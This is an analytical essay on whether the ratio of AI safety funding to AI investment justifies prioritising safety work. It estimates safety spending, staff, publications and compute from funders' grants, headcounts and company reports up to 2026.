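# Does the gap between AI safety funding and AI investment justify prioritising beneficial AI work?

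## The claim and the argument built on it

AI safety work aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and includes research, policy work and support for both. Capabilities work makes AI systems more capable, and includes the research, staff and computing power behind them. The world spends far more on capabilities than on safety, and people who worry about AI often cite the difference when they advise others where to work or donate.

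One prominent source of that advice is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career guidance and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Ben Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford. It considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others, and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its advice is for people who have some choice of career and enough security to make helping the world a main aim, especially those aged 18 to 45 in the United States and Britain. In early 2025 it moved most of its effort to AI. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, and over 3,000 had reported changing their career plans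 significantly because of it, so some readers do change jobs when it describes a field as short of people.

### The wording in 2022 and in 2026

The 2022 version of the claim compared amounts of spending. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, then the organisation's profile of the problem, Hilton (2022) estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while "billions" went to advancing AI capabilities. He also estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

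The word "billions" covers a wide range of estimates. Hilton began with the 2020 expenses of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which were about £1 billion. He guessed that DeepMind accounted for a tenth of all capabilities spending, which gave a total of about £10 billion. His upper bound was the whole AI sector's 2021 revenue of about $340 billion, and his lower bound was $1 billion. He added that even the lower bound would be around 100 times what safety received, but this looks like a slip, since $1 billion is 20 times $50 million. His figures imply that the ratio could be anything from 20 to 1 up to 6,800 to 1, with a central guess a little above 200 to 1. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, a digest for other readers, gives the organisation's estimate as about 1,000 to 1. That is within the range, but Hilton's footnote gives no reason to choose that figure over others.

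*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, compares the about 1,000 people who research AI alignment and control with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that companies and investors put into building more powerful AI. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as intended, and control means safeguards that prevent disaster if alignment fails. A headcount and a dollar figure can't give a funding ratio, but a chart in the same guide puts spending on alignment and control at $1 billion a year, a rough upper estimate that counts only government and grant money. That makes the ratio a few hundred to one, which is roughly Hilton's central guess in 2022.

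Taken at face value, safety funding grew about twentyfold between the two editions, while the ratio barely changed. The twentyfold figure is only rough, because the two estimates use different definitions of the field and the later one is deliberately generous. Still, it shows that the claim is ambiguous about what counts as neglect. AI safety is much less neglected than it was in 2020 if the measure is money already in the field, but about as neglected as before if the measure is the ratio.

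### The argument in steps

Written out, the route from these figures to a job or a donation looks like this:

1. AI safety work gets few people and little money.
2. AI development gets a great many people and a great deal of money.
3. So AI safety work is neglected.
4. So an extra worker or an extra dollar does unusually much good there.
5. So people who suit the work should take it up, and people with money to give should give to it.

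The organisation's own case has more steps than this bare version. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* starts by claiming that AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields. It then argues that this could transform society, that the change could come very fast, and that it would bring major dangers, some of them existential (threatening human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects). It adds only at the end that work on these dangers is tractable but neglected. The two counts in the bare version support only the claim that this work is neglected.

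The rest of the argument needs its own evidence, starting with the stakes. A field can be small because its problem is small, and spending figures can't rule that out. Hilton guessed at a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and noted that some experts go as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. 80,000 Hours also reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. All else equal, the work is about eight times as valuable on the first estimate as on the second, regardless of how much AI companies spend.

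The next consideration is tractability, meaning whether more effort would achieve anything. Hilton called the problem moderately tractable but said he was highly uncertain. A reader replied under his post that some safety research might make things worse, because better tools for understanding AI systems could give companies the confidence to deploy them sooner. Someone replying on Hilton's behalf argued that people who aim at a goal will on the whole move things towards it, but granted that the difficulty of telling what works counts against a career in the field. That concession seems fair, but step 4 holds only if this difficulty counts only slightly against such a career.

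Step 5 concerns the individual. 80,000 Hours does not think everyone should work on its top-ranked problem, and would rather someone take an excellent opening on a second-tier problem than a mediocre one on the top one.

The remaining middle step is to infer the value of the next dollar in one budget from the ratio between the two budgets. This step is the least obvious part of the argument, and it depends on what "neglected" means.

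### What "neglected" means

The vocabulary comes from a framework that Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours developed with researchers at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good done by an extra unit of resources into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability, which the framework calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go towards it.

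Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. An earlier edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*, illustrates this with a fruit tree, where pickers take the low fruit first and each later piece takes more effort. This makes average value, the good done so far divided by everything spent so far, different from marginal value, the good that the next dollar or worker will do. Somebody deciding where to give needs to know the marginal value. Childhood immunisation has a very high average value, but governments and large foundations already pursue it hard, so 80,000 Hours thinks it less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

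The two are easy to mix up, even for people who know the difference. A note in the 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours supposes that 10,000 people could together cut the risk from AI by one percentage point. On a world population of eight billion that is worth at least 80 million lives, or 8,000 lives per person. But 8,000 is an average over all 10,000 people. If the early arrivals take the best projects, the last person to join contributes less than that, perhaps far less, and a reader who is thinking of joining needs a figure for their own place in the queue. (With a thousand or so people in the field, that place is still fairly near the front.)

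The framework also comes with two warnings. First, neglect is a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet hardly any institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Second, the framework requires measuring scale and resources for the same problem. The figure of about 1,000 people covers alignment and control, while 80,000 Hours counts a few thousand people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. Pairing the smaller count with the larger set of risks would make the field look more neglected than it is.

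This definition of neglectedness counts only the resources going towards a solution, so the result would be the same if AI companies halved their budgets. 80,000 Hours also leaves out the hundreds of billions spent on building AI when it estimates how much more an extra person achieves on AI risk than on global health. It starts from the fact that AI risk gets under 1% as much money as global health. It assumes that each doubling of resources produces the same progress, which implies a hundredfold advantage if the two problems are equally large. It then adjusts upwards because extinction would be worse and downwards because AI is less tractable, and settles on a factor of about 100. Elsewhere, it compares the few thousand people working on AI risk with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organisation.

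AI investment could still matter because it might bring dangerous systems sooner, raising the stakes. It might also be a sign that safety is neglected for a bad reason. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument, pointing out that AI companies want to make money and are under pressure to move fast, and don't fully account for the risks they impose on everyone else. But these are separate arguments, and each needs support other than the size of the ratio.

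### Three things called a "funding gap"

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "funding gap", which people use for at least three different quantities.

The spending ratio is AI investment divided by safety spending in the same period, as in Hilton's comparison of billions with $50 million.

The shortfall is the difference between what society spends on safety and what it should spend according to a cost-benefit estimate. 80,000 Hours claims a shortfall, measured in people, when it calls the present workforce "far fewer than we think is warranted". Judging whether there is a shortfall requires a view about how large the risk is and how much an extra dollar would reduce it, so two people can agree on every budget figure and still disagree about whether one exists.

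Room for more funding is the additional money that existing or new projects could use well. This quantity is the most directly relevant to a donor's decision.

An invented example shows how widely the spending ratio, the room for more funding and the shortfall can differ. Suppose oil companies spend $10 billion a year drilling in one sea, and a single laboratory spends $2 million a year studying a rare fault that can make their wells blow out. The spending ratio is 5,000 to 1. The only four people in the world who understand the fault already work at the laboratory, and none of them has time to train a fifth. Their one test rig runs day and night, and a second, already paid for, will take three years to build. Another million dollars donated this year would sit in the bank, so the room for more funding is zero. An economist might still estimate that research of this kind would be worth $50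 million a year if there were people to do it, which makes a shortfall of $48 million. If steel prices then rose until the same wells cost $20 billion, the ratio would double to 10,000 to 1, but the room for more funding would still be zero.

AI safety has had the same kind of problem as the laboratory. When asked in 2022 why only 300 people worked on the risk after so many years of attention from effective altruists, Hilton said one bottleneck was mentoring capacity, because the field had very few senior people who could help others enter. A spending ratio doesn't measure a shortage of mentors, but the shortage can make the ratio look worse, because money that nobody can use well tends to stay unspent.

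### Beneficial AI work

Beneficial AI work includes all AI safety work, plus other work meant to make the arrival of advanced AI go well for everyone. Testing whether a model will deceive its operators is both. Studying what people would owe to AI systems that turned out to be conscious, or building AI tools to help governments make decisions, may be beneficial AI work without preventing any particular catastrophe. The distinction is blurry, since better-run governments would presumably handle catastrophes better too.

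80,000 Hours now describes its focus as "making advanced AI go well", though it keeps most of its attention on existential dangers. This shift from the narrow class of work to the wide one matters for the argument because evidence that the first is neglected doesn't automatically apply to the second. The figure of 1,000 people covers only researchers on alignment and control, so each other branch needs its own count. According to the 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, tens of people work directly on stopping anyone from using AI to concentrate power, and only a handful work on how to treat digital minds, which makes both branches far more neglected than alignment. The guide suggests that the right person could have an even greater impact by helping to pioneer one of the newest branches, such as digital minds or AI tools for governance, than by working on its top three problems. Its reason is again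 how few people already work in those branches, not the size of AI companies' budgets.

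## Counting the money spent on safety

National statistics don't list AI safety spending separately, so anyone who wants a total has to work it out themselves. People add up budgets or grants, estimate what safety teams inside AI companies cost, count a share of university research spending, or look up what governments have set aside. Even for one funder in one year, the available figures can differ by a factor of six, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts.

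### Adding up budgets and grants

The AI safety field was once small enough to add up its spending one organisation at a time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

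The count included only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It counted part of the budget of any organisation that did this only some of the time. It left out near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer science that might help, such as methods for verifying that software behaves as intended.

The count was also meant to record each dollar in the year it paid for work, rather than the year it was awarded. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded research grants. University bureaucracies take months to pass such money on, so grantees were assumed to have spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

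The count assumed that each researcher at a company cost $300,000, including overheads and computing. A researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore cost about ten times as much as before, raising the total even if the research stayed the same. Several leading researchers did move to OpenAI and Google DeepMind around then, so some of the growth in 2016 came from higher pay.

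Later totals are mostly sums of grants, because the larger funders publish theirs. For 2024 the sum is $111.2 million. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million, and the US National Science Foundation gave $10 million. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for outside researchers, provided $9.9 million. The rest came from the Future of Life Institute ($5 million), the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million), a joint fund of the big AI companies ($3 million), the crowdfunding site Manifund ($1.5 million) and smaller donors ($1 million).

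This total covers research aimed at risks from advanced AI, but not work on jobs, fairness, privacy or disinformation. It also leaves out the companies' own safety teams, nearly all university research and the government safety institutes, so it mostly measures philanthropy.

An earlier projection for the same year was $189 million. It included $30 million for company teams and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which is in the later sum. It also included $30 million in grants from the Future of Life Institute, a guess that assumed the institute would spread a huge cryptocurrency donation over ten years. The institute's announced grants came to about $5 million. These three items account for $75 million of the $78 million difference, and the differences in the other entries roughly cancel out.

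### What company safety teams cost

AI companies pay for safety research out of their own budgets, so this spending doesn't appear in grant databases. The usual way to estimate it is to multiply the number of people on the safety team by their average salary, then double the result to cover payroll taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The factor of two is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical safety lab.

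This method gave an estimate of $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the much smaller start-up Conjecture. The estimate depends heavily on the multiplier. The same teams would cost about $26 million with MIRI's ratio and about $53 million with Redwood's, a difference that covers most of that range.

The $32 million estimate is now far too low. It dates from when Anthropic had raised around $7 billion in total, and every number used to calculate it has probably risen since. The teams have grown, and their members cost more to employ. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the foundation encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for top talent. The multiplier is also doubtful because it comes from nonprofits, and companies very likely spend more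 on computing per researcher.

These errors compound quickly. In a hypothetical case where the teams are four times as large as before, pay has doubled, and the right multiplier is four instead of two, the estimate rises from $32 million to $512 million. That would put the companies' spending on a par with that of all philanthropists in 2025. A solid current figure is hard to find. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that AI companies are "investing substantial resources in model safety" but gave no amount. He co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience programme at its foundation, so he is about as well placed to know as anyone.

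Even a company that published its full accounts would have trouble separating safety spending from other spending. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. Every large developer now uses something like it because it makes models more useful to customers. Counting all of this work as safety spending would produce an enormous figure, but excluding it would leave out one of the field's main practical results. Promises of computing power are even harder to price. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, then disbanded the team in May 2024.

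### Universities and governments

Estimates for universities usually start with a large body of research and discount it by how relevant it seems. Because academia is so big, even a severe discount can leave a lot. By one rough calculation of this kind, universities contribute about as much to AI safety as funders in effective altruism do. A more cautious calculation for 2023 has a best guess of only $1 million, plus $10 million from the National Science Foundation. Its range spans a factor of nearly 300, from $220,000 for academics with ties to effective altruism to $64 million when everyone else's contribution is included.

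Estimates of safety spending are uncertain partly because it is unclear how much of a mixed programme to count. In 2022 Britain's national research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, across fields including health, agriculture, defence, the creative industries and "responsible and trustworthy AI". If 1% of this is safety work, it adds £1.2 million to the total, and if 20% is, it adds £23 million. For judging neglectedness, a broad count that includes a share of such programmes is closer to the right approach, since a useful result helps no matter who paid for it or why, but nobody has a good way of choosing the share.

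Government budgets are easier to find, though they are in different currencies and cover different periods. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which now has a budget of about £50 million a year. A separate British agency, ARIA, has a £59 million programme on AI with safety guarantees. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got $10 million in 2024. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. The European Union's AI Office has put about €9 million into evaluations of AI systems, in addition to its running costs.

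The British, American, Canadian and Australian institutes have a combined budget of around $85 million a year when each budget is spread over the years it covers. Counting Canada's five-year budget as a single year's spending would overstate its annual spending fivefold. Budgets are also a poor measure of how much work gets done. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the foundation's CEO, as saying that government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff.

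### Start-ups that sell AI security

Some totals also include investment in commercial start-ups. Protect AI raised $108.5 million, HiddenLayer $50 million, Goodfire $50 million, Gray Swan $40 million and Lakera $20 million. Together they raised $268.5 million over several years, more than twice the grant total for 2024.

There is a decent argument for counting at least part of this money. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which is a standard topic in AI safety. Publicly recorded grants specifically for interpretability total about $1 million, while Goodfire raised fifty times as much in a single round. Counting only grants would therefore make the topic look almost unfunded.

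Most of the other start-up investment is hard to count as safety spending. Investors expect a return, and their money pays for sales and marketing as well as research. A tool that stops a company's chatbot from leaking customer records is useful, but few people would call such a leak the severe harm that AI safety work exists to prevent. Acquisitions certainly don't belong in the count. The $634.5 million that Palo Alto Networks paid for Protect AI went to shareholders and funded no research. The sensible policy is to report start-up funding separately and say which start-ups do safety research.

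### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

As of August 2026, the largest grantmakers with public funding figures included Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests. Others were Schmidt Sciences, which spends the money of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation; and Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund.

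| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess from early grants and overall plans |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range of $20–40M |
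| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | New fund with no past grants to go by |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Guess |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | Plan to give ten times an earlier $400,000 |
| **Total** | **$541M** | **$1,780M** | |

The total leaves out two small funds whose figures have no clear year, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (about $10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $3 million). Adding $85 million for the government institutes brings the 2025 total to a little over $600 million, without counting companies or universities. 80,000 Hours gives a rough upper estimate of $1 billion a year, which is between the 2025 figure and the total expected for 2026.

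One foundation, Coefficient Giving, accounts for more than half of each column. The $400 million for 2025 is the total of public grants from two of its funds. The foundation reports giving $351 million that year for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). Its description doesn't mention policy work, which may account for part of the difference. The foundation says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than its reported total for 2025.

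That forecast doesn't quite fit the foundation's overall giving, which is a rough check on it. Smith reported in September 2026 that the foundation would give away $2 billion that year across all its causes. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of this is a one-off allocation to global health charities. AI safety alone would use up the remaining $1 billion, but the foundation had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity and was expanding its work on farm animals. It may commit money faster than it pays it out, or $2 billion may just be a round number that the August grants pushed its giving past.

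Longview's entry is based on a figure from its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year, assuming the second half matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is less certain. Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but the programme covers protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. Only the last is clearly AI safety work in the narrow sense, although parts of the biosecurity and cybersecurity work would qualify under a broader definition. The two entries together make up a third of the 2026 total.

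### Money counted twice

Funders give to other funders, which makes it easy to count a dollar more than once. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. The National Science Foundation's $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. He and Tallinn are both backing Lightcone Commons, so some of its grants come from people who appear elsewhere in the table.

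Combining methods makes the problem worse. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's main supporters. All three are already in the table, so adding FAR.AI's budget to the table's total would count much of that money twice.

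Company money can also end up inside government programmes. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI gave the money in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The contribution brought the fund to more than £27 million, and a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant. The same $7.5 million could therefore reasonably be counted as company spending, as government spending and as philanthropy.

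Counting the money at only one point in the chain avoids this, for instance where it leaves its original owner or where a research organisation spends it. The error in the table above is probably small, because the funds most likely to be passing on other funders' money in 2026 (Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot) together account for $30 million, under 2% of the total.

### New money or a wider definition

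Total safety funding was put at $111 million for 2024 and is expected to be $1,780 million for 2026. Part of this sixteenfold increase is due to the later total including kinds of work and funders that the earlier one left out.

Figures for a single funder's safety spending in a single year can differ widely. Open Philanthropy's grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety research in 2024, while the foundation has given a figure of about $50 million. Another total for its 2024 grants is $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, says it committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. These figures can all be right because they cover different sets of grants.

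Replacing the $63.6 million in the 2024 total with the foundation's own figure of $168 million raises the total to about $216 million. The 2024 total also omits Longview, which directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. Adding $30 million for Longview in 2024 brings the total to roughly $246 million. Wider coverage therefore multiplies the total by slightly more than two, and new money multiplies it by about seven. Without the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain $250 million, the growth from new money is closer to sixfold.

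Coefficient Giving's own series shows a similar rise without these adjustments. On one definition, the total rose from $168 million to $351 million and then to a forecast of over $1 billion, also about a sixfold increase in two years. The series covers only one funder and the last figure is partly a forecast, but it is the most reliable evidence that most of the rise is real.

### Pledged, granted and spent

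A pledge is a statement of intent, a grant is a decision to pay a particular recipient, and spending happens when the recipient hires someone or runs an experiment. Years can pass between these stages, and some of the money never arrives. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt that November, and some grantees had to return the money they had received.

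The OpenAI Foundation's pledges show how far a headline total can be from the amount promised for a single year. The foundation owns around a quarter of OpenAI, and in October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that this pledge had no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation also pledged at least $1 billion within a year, across all its programmes.

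The OpenAI Foundation's earlier giving was modest. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The 2024 safety funding total includes $9.9 million for Superalignment Fast Grants, which is more than the foundation paid out that year. Either the company itself paid most of those grants, or much of the money was paid in other years.

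A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) put the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations. Observer reports that $40.5 million of grants that year went to 208 community nonprofits, which left almost nothing for AI safety, so the zero in the table is about right. By December 2026 the foundation had committed or paid out a good part of the new money. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Both amounts cover all its programmes, including the large one on curing diseases.

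Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments too, and many of them cover several years. It reports grants of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Together they add about $138 million to the commitments for 2026, but if the recipients spend evenly, they will use only about $58 million a year. The foundation also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that will need time to hire people before it can spend that much.

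Actual spending in 2026 is probably well below the $1.8 billion committed, because some of that money will support work in 2027 and later. If half of the commitments pay for later years, philanthropic spending in 2026 is about $900 million, and the spending ratio is twice as high as the $1.8 billion total implies.

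## Counting people, papers and computing power

Grant totals miss the safety work that companies and universities pay for out of larger budgets, which outsiders usually can't see. Counting safety staff by job title, or academic papers on safety, gives a rough idea of the field's size regardless of who paid. So does the computing power used in safety experiments, which companies can measure.

### People

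By one count from September 2025, the AI safety workforce was about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work adding up to it. About 600 FTE went to technical research and about 500 to non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In a 2022 version of the same count, the figures were 300 and 100.

The person behind the count used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then looked at each one's website, LinkedIn presence and publications to guess how many of its staff worked on safety. The estimates are 50 technical and 25 governance staff for Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 staff for the European AI Office, but most entries are groups of ten or fewer.

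This method misses anyone who works on safety at an organisation that isn't on the list. A machine learning professor who spends half the week making models harder to misuse probably won't appear. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI made this objection and added that the list had 10 people for the centre when the right number was about 18. The list also left out several Chinese groups. In 2026, after somebody extrapolated the count to about 1,400 people, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied in a personal capacity that the true number was probably higher, because the count had too few company staff and left out academics doing relevant work.

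Some entries are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was listed with 25 people, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did work specifically relevant to governing advanced AI. The original list also included one group twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. These errors are probably smaller than the omissions.

Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from past revisions. The 2022 version had fewer than 50 technical researchers working in 2016, while the 2025 version had more than 100 for that year. If later revisions follow the same pattern, the reader argued, the true number is 50 to 100% higher than the 2025 figure. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers, in line with 80,000 Hours' estimate of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control.

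I'd put less weight on the revisions than that, because the

 two versions fill in the past differently. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 version gives each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the early years but doesn't show that anyone is missing from 2025. It also makes growth look too slow. The fitted curve for technical staff rises 21% a year, while going from 300 to 600 in three years takes 26%.

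The non-technical total rose fivefold in three years, partly because the later list is more complete. Some of the growth looks real, because the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300. The total also doesn't show how unevenly people are spread across tasks. A separate count of American organisations found about 200 full-time-equivalent staff researching AI governance and only 56 advocating to policymakers and the public.

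### Safety staff at the leading companies

Company staff are the hardest to count from outside. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) tried to count the people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies wouldn't give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her column, reports 373 such people out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

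Glass.ai used a generous definition. It looked for people who keep AI systems secure or stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis, as well as people who work on alignment. It also considered staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. But a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work publicly.

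OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply. The companies have an interest in a higher number, but they are probably right that the estimates are too low, at least on a definition as broad as Glass.ai's.

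Olson's figures also support the complaint that the September 2025 count includes too few company staff. That count's original lists had 40 people at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, including governance staff, and no entry for xAI. Replacing those 105 people with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the field's total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Some of the difference comes from the wider definition and some from six months of hiring, so the correction is likely too big for narrowly defined AI safety work.

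Counting people also gives everyone's work equal weight. Olson notes that at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She uses this to argue that technology firms get a lot of good publicity from small humanitarian efforts. Her example is also a reason not to assume that a team with 3% of the staff produces 3% of the value.

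### Papers

Publication counts capture much of the university research that lists of organisations miss. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, looks for AI safety research in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that there were about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, with the field growing 312% over the period. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so safety's share of citations was closer to 3.5%.

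There is no standard category for AI safety research, so ETO wrote its own definition, which covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO built simple rules to predict those labels from keywords and other clues. It kept the rules whose picks matched the hand labels at least 74% of the time. ETO used those rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in the database.

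The definition is much broader than preventing severe harm. It includes research on biased credit scoring, on explaining a model's decisions, and on systems that fail when real conditions differ from their training data. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles on ETO's list, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it leaves out most policy research and any study of how AI might destabilise governments.

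ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, cover a much broader field than the headcounts do. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether, or more than 9,000 a year. To write them all, the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount would each have had to produce about 15 a year. Most of the articles must therefore come from people the headcount leaves out, many of them working on problems that advocates of AI safety don't have in mind.

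The same data allow a rough update of the 2% share. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million articles. Safety's share would then be just under 3%. ETO improved its data on authors and research fields between editions, so part of the rise from 2% may come from those changes.

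A different count gives a much higher share for the most recent year. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Their share over the whole period was 4.2%, not far from ETO's figure, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a multi-year average with the latest year. Some of the growth may come from researchers describing similar work differently now that safety is a more popular topic.

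All of these shares probably overstate how much AI research is about safety, because they cover only published work. AI companies typically keep secret the details of how they build their most powerful models. If they are more willing to publish safety research than research that would help a competitor, the unpublished research is mostly about capabilities.

### Computing power

Outsiders can't observe how a company divides its computing power, so the available figures come from the companies. The best-known is the 20% share that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023. If the team had used its allocation evenly over the promised four years, it could have used at most a quarter before OpenAI disbanded the team. Mint reports that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI.

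Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the 20% figure would have been misleading for later years, because it applied only to the computing power the company had already secured in 2023. If OpenAI's total had then grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2% of it.

Anthropic published a measurement in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

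Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. This rule could matter a lot, given how much research does both. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses almost no computing power, while a colleague training a new model can use an enormous amount. Safety's share of researchers could therefore be well above 6%.

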